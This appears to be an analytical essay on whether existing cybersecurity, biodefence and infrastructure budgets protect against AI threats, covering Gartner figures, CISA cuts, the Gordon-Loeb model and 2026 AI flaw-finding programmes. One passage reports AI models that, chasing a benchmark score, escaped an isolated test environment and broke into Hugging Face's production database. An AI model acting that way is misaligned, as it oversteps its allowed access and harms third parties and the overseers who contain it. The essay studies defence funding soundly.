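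The market for securing AI is growing much faster, and Gartner expects it to reach almost $7.7 billion in 2028. Its products protect companies' own AI systems. AI application security ($508 million in 2026) protects software built on AI models. AI usage control ($433 million) governs which AI tools employees use and how. Governance platforms ($275 million) help companies make their AI comply with the law and their own policies, and gateways ($251 million) control the traffic between a company's software and the AI models it uses. Gartner puts nearly half of the market under "other". Gartner also expects more than half of successful attacks on AI agents to exploit weak access controls or use prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI reads. A company that bought all of these products would gain little protection against an AI system attacking it from outside.

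Some of this spending could still help against a takeover. In the scenario 80,000 Hours describes, the dangerous systems start out working inside a company, and limits on what an AI agent can open, send or change would hinder them. But Software Strategies Blog reports a Gartner finding that half of organisations have no defined approach to limiting what their AI agents can access.

Gartner also has a much larger category, AI-amplified security, which covers security products that use AI, whoever the attacker is. Software Strategies Blog puts it at $48.5 billion in 2026, or 19.6% of all security spending, and explains that this is part of the existing total, not extra money. Counting it as AI-specific hardening would raise the AI-specific share of security spending from about 1% to about 20%, mostly by relabelling products that companies already buy to stop ordinary criminals.

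### Federal cyber budgets

Most of the $12.5 billion that US civilian departments spend on cybersecurity protects their own networks and records. Under the 2027 proposal, the Department of Homeland Security would get about $3.0 billion, while Justice, Energy and Veterans Affairs would each get between $1 billion and $1.3 billion. The proposed 2% cut may not happen, because GovWin IQ's figures show departments on course to spend about $800 million more in 2026 than the White House originally requested.

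Military spending is rising quickly. Of the $20.5 billion proposed for 2027, $12.1 billion would sustain and extend the protection of weapons, military infrastructure and supply chains, $633 million would go to research, and $7.7 billion would go to cyber operations, including $4.1 billion for Cyber Command. Cyber operations include attacks on other countries' systems, so not all of this money counts as defence.

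The defensive part doesn't cover the whole country either. Emerson Brooking, who used to work on cyber policy at the Pentagon, says in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) that defending all US networks is explicitly not the mission of the military's cyber forces, though many people misunderstand this. The civilian side of that job fell to CISA.

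### The cuts at CISA

Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018 to help federal agencies, infrastructure operators and private companies defend themselves. Its funding is the part of the federal cyber budget that matters most to a poorly protected water company.

The budget of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) fell from about $2.9 billion in 2025 to $2.6 billion in 2026. The White House had asked for a cut of $495 million, but Congress cut only around $300 million. For 2027 the White House proposed $2.49 billion, while the House Appropriations Committee's *Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027* provides $2.4 billion. Security Management's *White House Budget Proposal Would Spike Spending for Defense* reported a proposed cut of $707 million, based on the White House's summary of its plans, but the detailed budget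 documents put the proposed budget $386 million below the 2025 level.

The loss of staff is proportionally larger. CISA had about 3,732 funded positions before the cuts, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1,000 positions* (2025). Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that nearly 1,000 employees had left or lost their jobs by August 2026, and that the acting director planned to hire about 300. The Congressional Research Service found that by the end of March 2026 CISA had fewer staff than even the 2,865 that the 2027 proposal would fund. Restoring the money alone therefore wouldn't quickly restore the agency's capacity, because it would also have to recruit and train people.

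The proposed cuts fall most heavily on the help that CISA gives to others. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the 2027 plan would:

- eliminate about 60% of the penetration tests, in which CISA's staff try to break into an infrastructure operator's systems to find its weaknesses, or roughly 240 tests
- remove 71 of the field advisers who help local governments and utilities
- cut funding by 75% for CyberSentry, which manages sensors that detect intruders on infrastructure networks
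- add $66 million for equipment and software that protect the federal government's own networks.

CISA has already begun to withdraw some of this help, ending six kinds of free security assessment for infrastructure operators in late August 2026. It called the services redundant and attributes the planned savings on CyberSentry to better technology. Those explanations may hold for large operators that can buy a similar test from a private company, but they are less convincing for small ones. James Lewis, who worked on US cyber policy under earlier administrations, told McKay that many water utilities have about a dozen employees, one of whom handles cybersecurity in his spare time.

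Lewis also thinks that CISA has ceased to be functional, which seems too strong for an agency that still has $2.6 billion a year. But its budget shrank by about $0.3 billion between 2025 and 2026, a cut that is invisible in the worldwide total because total security spending grew by roughly $30 billion. Objectors are right that total spending is growing, but the extra money may not reach a town's waterworks at all.

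### Biodefence

The four main US programmes for developing, buying and storing medical defences received $3.2 billion in 2026, slightly more than in 2025. The US government spends nearly nine times as much on civilian and military cybersecurity. This ratio somewhat overstates the gap, because the $3.2 billion leaves out research at the National Institutes of Health and the Pentagon's programme against chemical and biological weapons.

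The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to turn promising vaccines, drugs and tests into products. Project BioShield buys products for use after an attack, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores medicines and supplies. These programs mainly protect people in the United States, although a vaccine developed with BARDA's money can later save lives elsewhere.

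Most of the money goes to known threats. In its multi-year budget for these programmes, ASPR (2026) gives pandemic influenza the largest investment of any single threat, followed by broad-spectrum drugs against microbes that resist existing treatments. The operating plan for 2026 sets aside only $10 million, or 0.3% of the $3.2 billion, for "Disease X", a placeholder for a disease nobody has identified yet. The Department of Homeland Security has another $40 million for research on a system to detect biological threats. The House bill for 2027 would raise that to $50 million.

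Much of the apparent cut in the 2027 proposal may be reorganisation. BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile would together lose $582 million, while Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense would grow from $10 million to $327 million and a new line for management and operations would receive $290 million. The two increases total $607 million, slightly more than the three cuts. ASPR warns that it has not adjusted its figures to make the years comparable, so the table alone does not show how much money medical defence would lose. The agency as a whole would still lose $356 million, according to AABB's *President Trump Proposes Cuts to HHS Funding in 2027 Budget* (2026). The House's health bill would instead increase spending on developing and buying medical defences by $105 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*.

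A budget can also stay steady while what it buys changes. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Developers can redesign mRNA vaccines for a new virus unusually quickly, so the decision removed one of the more adaptable defences in the portfolio. Yet BARDA's budget rose from $1,015 million in 2025 to $1,050 million in 2026.

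Estimates of how much the programmes need vary widely. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* describes a plan in which the agencies sought $33.2 billion for BARDA over three years, against $5.3 billion if funding stayed at 2026 levels. (That baseline is higher than BARDA's own line in the table, probably because BARDA also manages BioShield's purchases.) The Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry coalition, asked for far less, about $4.4 billion for 2027 across the four main programmes, which is some 37% more than they received in 2026. Both groups have an interest in a larger budget, so neither figure is a neutral measure of need. But ASPR acknowledges that the stockpile's budget has not kept up with the cost of what it is supposed to hold, and up to 13 newly developed products are due to enter it by 2029.

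Other rich countries also fund biodefence. The British government's 2023 Biological Security Strategy cites investment of about £1.5 billion a year. The strategy covers animal and plant diseases as well as human ones, so the figure is not directly comparable with the American one.

### Power, water and hospitals

Utilities pay for most of their own security, and regulated ones generally recover the cost from customers with a regulator's approval. Their purchases of security products and services fall within Gartner's world total, but the published figures don't separate them from spending by banks or retailers. This makes premise 1 hard to test for infrastructure. Chaver judged the field to be relatively well-resourced, which may be true of large power companies but not of small water utilities.

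Federal grants are easier to trace, and most are for emergencies other than cyberattacks. Of the $3.8 billion for preparedness grants and training in 2026, $684 million helps fire departments hire and equip firefighters. Another $300 million protects houses of worship and other nonprofits at risk of terrorism, and $85.5 million supports cooperation between law enforcement agencies at the border. Firefighters would help after an attack on the power grid but wouldn't make the grid harder to break into.

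Congress has also kept a grant programme for state and local cybersecurity going, CyberScoop reported. A larger source of money, the 2021 infrastructure law, is running out. The law provided $6.1 billion over five years to four homeland security accounts, including CISA's fund for responding to serious cyber incidents. The last instalment, $1.02 billion, became available in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations*.

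The White House and the House both support cutting funding for hospital preparedness. The White House would end the $240 million Hospital Preparedness Program and move related activities to a programme at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The House bill would cut $237 million from the Hospital Preparedness Program, R&D World reports. The White House would also stop funding the Medical Reserve Corps, whose more than 260,000 volunteers help communities during emergencies, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights*. These programmes prepare hospitals and communities to cope with many patients at once, whether the cause is a hurricane or an engineered virus.

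By far the largest federal sum in this area goes to the Disaster Relief Fund, which received $26.4 billion in 2026, ten times CISA's budget. The fund helps communities rebuild, but Ackva's point about money that comes too late applies to it.

### How much of the money is AI-specific

No published figure shows how much governments and companies spend on defending against attacks by AI systems. The closest available lines measure something else:

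- **Securing AI systems.** This market makes up about 1% of worldwide security spending, but it mostly protects the buyer's own AI.
- **AI at Cyber Command.** The command has requested $138 million for AI in cyber operations, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). The size of the increase implies that it had only about $5 million the year before. The money would pay for using AI in intelligence and attack as well as defence, and it would still be under 1% of the military's cyber budget.
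- **Homeland security research.** The 2027 proposal includes $73.9 million for research on cybersecurity, infrastructure and national resilience, as GovWin IQ's *Department of Homeland Security FY 2027 Budget Request Highlights* describes. AI security is one of several topics that would share it.

None of the main biodefence budget lines is specific to AI. The $10 million for Disease X comes closest, because an AI-designed pathogen might not resemble any pathogen covered by the stockpile's plans, but that programme would be worth having even without AI. Federal grants for power, water and hospitals also have no identifiable AI-specific portion.

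The best available estimate is that about 1% of cybersecurity spending goes to securing AI systems. The share spent on defending against AI attackers is unknown, and could be larger than the amount labelled as AI-specific suggests. A company that replaces old software because AI has made its flaws easier to find will record the cost as ordinary security spending. Some of the organisations that joined the programmes launched in 2026 in response to AI's hacking abilities may do the same.

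## Why would large security budgets leave threats from AI uncovered?

Even when security budgets are large, valuable work can go unfunded because the people who control the budgets wouldn't bear the losses it would prevent, or don't expect those losses. But ordinary security also gives some protection against AI, and some projects lack money because they aren't worth doing.

### Losses that fall on other people

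An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person deciding how much to spend. If hackers shut down a water company, the town loses its water, but the company's accounts include only its own lost revenue.

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, set out the standard model of how much a company should spend on security. It uses four quantities:

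- v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra.
- L is the company's loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks.
- z is the extra money the company spends on security.
- α measures how quickly that money reduces the risk.

In a simple version of the model, spending z cuts an attack's chance of success from v to v/(αz + 1). The company chooses z to minimise the sum of its expected loss and its spending:

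total cost = vL/(αz + 1) + z

It stops spending when the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of its own expected loss, which happens at:

z = (√(vαL) − 1)/α

Suppose v is 0.5, α is 0.00001, an attack is certain, and a breach would cost the company $1 million. The company spends about $124,000, which cuts the chance of a breach from 50% to about 22%. Suppose the breach would also cost other people $9 million. Counting everyone's losses, L is $10 million, and the best amount to spend is about $607,000, which would cut the chance to about 7%.

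When the company stops spending at $124,000, the next dollar would prevent $1 of its own expected losses and $9 of other people's. A thousand such companies would spend $124 million in total, and another dollar at any of them would still prevent $10 of expected losses. Premise 1 of the objection can therefore be true while premise 2 is false, because a field can have a vast total budget even if each company in it spends too little.

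With this α, extra security costs more than it saves for a company whose own expected loss, vL, is below $100,000, so the company would buy none. A small water utility that expects to lose $80,000 would spend nothing extra, even if a breach would cost the town $9 million and the best amount to spend, counting the town's loss, was about $577,000.

The model's best-known finding is that a company should spend at most about 37% (1/e) of its expected loss on security. The company in the example spends about 25%. So even a well-run company deliberately leaves itself exposed to a good deal of risk. Gordon and Loeb proved the limit for two families of formulas linking spending to risk, and according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, mathematicians later extended it to many more. But *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) reports that Willemson found formulas that meet the original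 conditions but put the best level of spending close to 50% of the expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national or public assets, the cases that matter most for an AI takeover. They also assume that security has no fixed costs and that the company can't change the chance of an attack. The worked example therefore shows why companies would spend too little, but not how large the shortfall is for any real defence.

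*The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) extends the model to an attacker who uses AI and adapts to the defences in place. If attackers look for the most profitable target, one company's better defences may send them to another company. Bono argues that companies may therefore spend too much on private defence, although this is extrapolated from the model, not proved. If it is right, some of the world's security spending moves attacks from one company to another without preventing them.

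AI companies face the same incentives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that those that invest heavily risk falling behind faster rivals. If a company lost control of its AI system, its losses would be limited to what it owns, but the harm to the rest of the world could be far greater.

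### Defences with many users and no natural payer

A public good benefits people whether or not they pay for it, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Suppose securing a free software library would cost $1 million and save each of the 10,000 companies that use it $1,000. The work would save them $10 million in total, but no company would pay more than $1,000 for it, and each would rather let the others pay.

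*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes companies that depend critically on open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, but contribute unevenly to its upkeep. Its maintainers often work on it at night and on weekends. AI has made it cheaper for well-funded companies to find flaws, but the maintainers still have to check each report, write a fix and release it.

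A big enough user may pay for everyone. If one company stood to lose $2 million from flaws in the library, it would gain by paying the whole $1 million. The public-goods argument is therefore weaker for software that a few giant companies depend on than for software that thousands of small utilities and clinics use.

Disease surveillance is also a public good. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (2026) says governments pay for surveillance and vaccination programmes for this reason, and argues that cybersecurity needs similar public support. In the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, points out that taxes can pay for public goods within a country, but no authority can tax every country that benefits from an early warning. Each government therefore has reason to hope that others will pay for safer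 laboratories and better surveillance.

Information about cyberattacks works in much the same way. A login that looks merely odd to one organisation may prove to be part of a campaign when a hundred organisations pool their records. In Bono's model, the attacker gains nothing from having more systems to attack if what a defender learns from an attack on one system fully improves detection on all its others. If nothing carries over, the protection of each system falls towards zero as the defender spreads its effort across more of them. Bono expects organisations to invest too little in sharing this information with each other. Even perfect sharing couldn't stop the initial break-in when attackers compromise a supplier and reach all its customers automatically.

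### Threats with no record of losses

L depends partly on the chance of an attack, and the obvious way to estimate that chance is from past attacks. Suppose the company in the worked example recognised a 5% chance of an AI attack that would cost it $20 million. L would double to $2 million, and the company's best level of spending would rise from $124,000 to about $216,000, assuming the same measures worked against both threats. If the company treats the chance as zero because no such attack has happened, it won't spend the extra $92,000.

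Security standards can also contain old assumptions about attackers. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) discusses Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of products. Evaluators can certify a product with known, unfixed flaws if they judge that only an exceptionally capable attacker could exploit them. Their judgement depends partly on how much time and expertise an attack would take, and AI reduces both. Yet evaluators revisit a certificate only when the product changes or the certificate expires, even if attacks become easier in the meantime.

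Sistany also accepts Adam Chlipala's argument that most software was safe mainly because the few people able to attack it had better uses for their time. That protection cost nothing, so no budget includes money to replace it.

Governments can neglect a threat even after several warnings. Leigh points out that SARS, H1N1 influenza, MERS, Ebola and Zika all came before COVID-19, but in early 2020 many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity. Budget officials have even less experience to draw on for an AI takeover, since one has never happened.

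This kind of gap can close without a philanthropist's help. If criminals use AI to rob companies, the companies will include those losses in their estimates and spend more on security. The threat-model argument is therefore weaker for defences against AI-assisted theft, and strongest for defences against attacks that may come without smaller ones first, such as the release of an engineered pathogen.

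### Why governments may undervalue catastrophes

Governments can pay for public goods and count losses that companies ignore, but they may still spend too little. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the cost-benefit tests the US government already uses justify much more spending on catastrophes, even if future generations count for nothing. They consider a ten-year package that includes vaccines, protective equipment, disease surveillance, measures against nuclear war and AI safety research. Their most cautious calculation runs:

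1. The package costs less than $400 billion and cuts the chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points.
2. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Across 330 million Americans, the package saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
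3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting that sum by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, about 1.6 times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. Using that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, they estimate that the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

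The 0.1-point reduction is a judgement, and the cautious result depends heavily on it. If the package cut the risk by only 0.05 points, the benefit would fall to $323 billion and the package would fail the test. The argument about ordinary pandemics is more secure. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, which is a yearly risk of roughly 1%. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering that risk by 0.2 percentage points, to roughly 0.8%, would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost.

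*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI alone. If a life is valued at about $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified even without counting future generations, but the right amount depends on how effectively the spending reduces it.

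Toby Ord, a philosopher whose risk estimates Shulman and Thornley use, commented on *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, an earlier version of their paper on the EA Forum. He pointed out that a package can pass the test on average while some of its parts fail. About $300 billion of the $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise is for biological defences, including $122 billion to build and run a nationwide system for detecting new pathogens in water and wastewater. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion. The cheaper items might easily be worth buying even if the largest were not. Thornley replied that each part would plausibly pass under less cautious assumptions.

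Ord also calculated that the package would fail a cost-benefit test by a factor of about 25 in Britain, which has a fifth of America's population and, by his estimate, values each life at about a fifth as much. Even if the benefit were 20 times the cost in America, it would be only 0.8 times the cost in Britain. The package could still be good value for the world, but a small country would have reason to hope that others paid for it. Thornley suggested that countries could share the cost.

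Martin and Pindyck (2014) point out in *Averting Catastrophes* that paying to prevent one catastrophe leaves people less to live on, which makes it more painful to pay for preventing the next. A society facing five catastrophes might do best to avert only three, even if averting each one alone would be worth the cost. This applies to projects that are large relative to the economy, or to a great many small ones taken together. It is some reason not to spend several percent of GDP on AI risk, but little reason to reject Shulman and Thornley's package, which would cost well under 1% of US GDP a year.

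If governments do undervalue catastrophes, that is a reason to give more to hardening, but it doesn't favour hardening over alignment research. Alignment research is also a public good, and its benefits go mostly to people who don't pay for it.

### What ordinary security already covers

An AI system trying to break into a power company would have to exploit a flaw, steal a password or fool an employee, just as a human attacker would. Access controls limit what either can reach with one stolen account, and offline backups let a company restore data that either has destroyed.

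An incident that Sistany recounts partly supports this argument. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a software flaw. They then used other flaws to reach the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack anything; they were pursuing a high score on a benchmark. Patching could not have blocked their first step, because nobody knew about the flaw. But the models got in by exploiting software flaws, which security teams already spend much of their time finding and repairing.

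Removing a weakness should protect better against AI than only making it slow or difficult to exploit, because an AI system can work on it all night. A flaw that certifiers dismissed as too laborious to exploit may be very useful to such a system.

Ordinary security also protects people only if somebody fixes the flaws. Sistany cites Verizon figures showing that in 2025 organisations fully repaired 26% of the flaws on a list of those under active attack, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Security teams' workload from these flaws grew by 78%, so they weren't neglecting the problem.

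Insurers and regulators can correct some externalities. An insurer may charge a well-protected company less, but it will consider harm to outsiders only if the company is legally liable for that harm. In the worked example, making the company liable for half of other people's $9 million loss would raise its best level of spending from $124,000 to about $424,000, closing more than 60% of the gap. Liability works less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it has.

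Current European rules leave room for delay. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a flaw in their products within 24 hours, but Sistany notes that the 24 hours start when attackers are actively exploiting the flaw, not when the manufacturer finds it. The Act doesn't require manufacturers to repair flaws until December 2027.

The share of ordinary security spending that also protects against AI will therefore vary greatly between defences. It is high for patching a hospital's computers and close to zero for monitoring a data centre for a rogue AI. An average across cybersecurity would make patching look more neglected than it is and monitoring look less neglected.

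### How to tell a gap from a bad idea

People can also cite externalities or short-sighted governments to justify funding a bad project. One way to check such a project is to repeat the calculation with everyone's losses included. For example, if a security measure reduced risk a hundred times more slowly per dollar than the one in the worked example, the best amount to spend on it would be zero, even with $10 million at stake for the company and everyone else combined.

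A serious weakness is not enough to justify a project either. In another version of their model, Gordon and Loeb find that a company with $400,000 at stake should protect information if an attack would have roughly a 10% to 70% chance of success, but not if the chance is higher, because protection would then cost too much.

It also matters who has already turned the project down. If a well-funded bank that understands a threat won't buy a product that would mainly protect the bank, the product is probably poor. But the bank's refusal to pay for software that protects thousands of other companies is only weak evidence against the software.

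The people who would have to use security work can often judge it better than its funder. For open-source software, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* proposes counting the repairs that maintainers accept per hour of their time, instead of the possible flaws found per dollar. A grant that produces thousands of unchecked reports would score well on possible flaws per dollar but might leave the maintainers worse off.

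A security project can also meet its goals without making attacks any harder. Sistany recounts that in 2004 Eric Rescorla asked whether finding security flaws was a good idea at all. If a program has a great many flaws, fixing one leaves an attacker with plenty of others. If someone else would soon have found the same flaw, finding it achieved less than it seems. A donor can check for the first problem by paying testers to try to break in before and after the work, and seeing whether breaking in has become harder.

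## Did money for cyber defence arrive once AI could find software flaws at scale?

Money for cyber defence arrived quickly in 2026, but most of it came as credits for AI companies' own products. The credits helped defenders find software flaws just as AI was making flaws easy to find. Much less money reached the people who fix the flaws and install the fixes. So premise 3 of the objection, that other funders would pay anyway, has held for some defensive work but not, so far, for work that depends on scarce staff.

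### Who paid, and how soon

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In under a month the model had found more than a thousand serious flaws in everyday software, according to *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), a Paris Peace Forum study of who pays for research on AI and hacking. Some had gone undetected through more than twenty years of human review.

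Anthropic kept Mythos from the public but launched a scheme for defenders on the same day. *Project Glasswing* (2026) let selected organisations use the model to search for flaws in their own software and in open-source software.

The Hugging Face breach in July was a second warning. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know whose models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) identified them as its own five days later.

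The table lists the main responses by companies and governments.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days after 7 April | Form of the money | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | 0 | Up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in cash | About 50 technology companies and software maintainers; the cash went to open-source foundations |
| 2 June | Executive order on AI and security (US) | 56 | Existing budgets | Federal agencies, with instructions to help local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks |
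| 14 July | Gold Eagle clearinghouse (US) | 98 | Existing budgets | Infrastructure companies and open-source projects |
| 3 September | Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (OpenAI) | 149 | $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support | Utilities, state and local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers |
| 24 October | Vulnerability centre and National Cyber Shield (UK) | 200 | £130 million of public money | Two national programmes, including £25 million for British AI and security firms |

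Anthropic could respond on the first day because it knew before anyone else what the model could do. A philanthropist could not have responded first, because only Anthropic could grant access to the unreleased model. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

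The US government mostly offered coordination. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 30 days to find out whether existing grant programmes had money for developers of AI tools that detect flaws. It made the whole plan "subject to the availability of appropriations". It also created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where agencies and companies share newly found flaws and decide which to fix first. The White House (2026) says the clearinghouse uses existing federal resources, and companies take part voluntarily (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026).

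Coordination helps when several teams scan the same software and report the same flaws. But CISA, one of the agencies running Gold Eagle, was losing funding and staff throughout this period.

OpenAI's offer of $1 billion is by far the largest, but it is credit for OpenAI's own products, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. The credits presumably cost the company less than their face value. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to organisations with few security staff, and the company wants them to use all the credits within six months. Applicants are not guaranteed any credits, according to OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

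OpenAI also had its own reasons to make the commitment. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) connects the announcement with the criticism that followed the Hugging Face breach, and notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. These motives are a reason not to count on another US$1 billion when the six months end, though they don't make the credits less useful.

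Britain made the clearest commitment of new public money, though it came last. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) lists £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, and £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which tests AI models for the government. Daybreak came 49 days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and the British package came 100 days after the disclosure.

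### Whether philanthropy had acted first

Philanthropists had been paying to protect small and poorly funded organisations for years, but had spent very little on defending against AI-assisted hacking. Craig Newmark Philanthropies pledged $100 million in 2022, mainly to protect American infrastructure and communities, four years before OpenAI made its offer to many of the same kinds of organisation. The Hewlett Foundation spent $160 million on cyber policy between 2014 and 2023, when it closed the programme as planned.

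Hewlett returned in July 2026 with $100 million over five years for a broader programme that makes protecting infrastructure from AI-enabled threats a core priority. The Paris Peace Forum also records $10 million in exploratory grants, apparently Hewlett's, from February, two months before Mythos. Before then, the Forum could identify hardly any philanthropic AI money going to hacking risks.

Philanthropists funded cyber defence for small operators before anyone else did, and they began funding AI-specific work at about the same time as everyone else. But Hewlett's funding is $20 million a year, while OpenAI wants defenders to use $1 billion in half a year. An objector can fairly say that a donor who spent 2025 preparing to buy AI security tools for water companies would have found a much larger funder working in the same area.

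Some of the money also arrived before the losses did. The security researcher Patrick Garrity said on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that reported flaws had risen sharply in the first half of 2026, but that the number attackers were exploiting had not grown from the year before. Anthropic committed its credits after seeing what its model could do, without waiting for criminals to do the same. This weakens the argument that organisations don't budget for threats with no record of losses, at least when a company can demonstrate the threat on real software.

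### What AI made cheaper

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the project's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in its first weeks. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

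AI has also reduced the work needed to prove that certain flaws are absent. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program has some property, such as never writing outside its own memory, and a computer can check each step of the proof. The best-known example, the seL4 operating system kernel, took 20 person-years to verify. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries.

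The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. The new proofs cover narrower properties, such as that certain test programs built from a library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Multiplying 123 by 20 person-years would therefore not give a valid estimate of the work saved. But narrow proofs still rule out whole classes of attack, and few open-source projects had the resources for any proof before.

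Lower costs let each dollar do more, which raises v in the displacement formula, but they also make it more likely that somebody else will pay, which raises p, so a donation doesn't necessarily become more valuable. Suppose AI makes a grant for finding flaws ten times as productive, so that v rises from 2 to 20, while p rises from 30% to 95% and freed money is worth u = 1. The grant's net value rises only from 1.7 to 1.95, because nearly all of the tenfold improvement would have happened without the donor.

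Fixing software flaws is now the bottleneck. Anthropic acknowledged in May that progress used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, report and patch them.

### Open-source maintainers

In Anthropic's scans of open-source software, the work slows down after the model has listed possible flaws, when people have to check and fix them. Staff at one of six outside security firms try to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. The software's maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to write and release a fix. Some maintainers ask for the unchecked findings instead, which saves the firms time but means the maintainers have to do the checking.

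*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded that, as of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 fixes (Anthropic, 2026). The share of reported flaws with a known fix had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

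Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic stopped reporting. The models have also found more than Anthropic has reported. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws on Anthropic's list, or about 17%.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of fixes. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period before details become public, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and the system for handling reports was already overloaded. The 90-day period no longer explains much, because even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those reports would still have had no known fix more than five months later.

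Anthropic's own figures suggest that flaws get fixed faster when paid staff do the work. Companies using its Claude Security product fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, far more than open-source maintainers had fixed in Anthropic's whole project by then. Anthropic says this is because the companies were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower reporting process. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

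Two outside critics think the figures overstate the danger. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it strange that so few flaws had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without publishing details. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the public ledger in September. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. He also found 202 fixes in the ledger, compared with the 421 reported on the dashboard.

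Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check his counts against the ledger. Anthropic's outside firms confirm 94% of the findings they review, but that figure includes flaws that others had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it is consistent with his counts.

If the critics are right, the backlog contains fewer dangerous flaws than it seems to, but the case for paying maintainers gets stronger, because they have to read false or exaggerated reports before rejecting them. When Mythos reported five flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, only one was a real vulnerability.

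Fixing the backlog would cost far less than the credits on offer are worth. If each of the 4,458 flaws took two days of skilled work at $1,000 a day, fixing them all would cost about $9 million, less than 1% of the value of OpenAI's offer. At ten days each, it would cost about $45 million. The only cash for this work in either company's announcement is the $4 million that Anthropic gave to open-source foundations. The main limit may be the number of people who know each project well enough to change it safely. Money can't quickly increase that number, but it can let those people do this work without having to fit it around another job.

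AI may shrink this gap too. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos to write fixes as well as find flaws, and in June Anthropic was discussing how to scale up review and patching of open-source software. Maintainers can get OpenAI's credits for the same purpose. But someone responsible for the project still has to decide whether an AI-written fix is safe to release, and a donor could pay for that person's time now.

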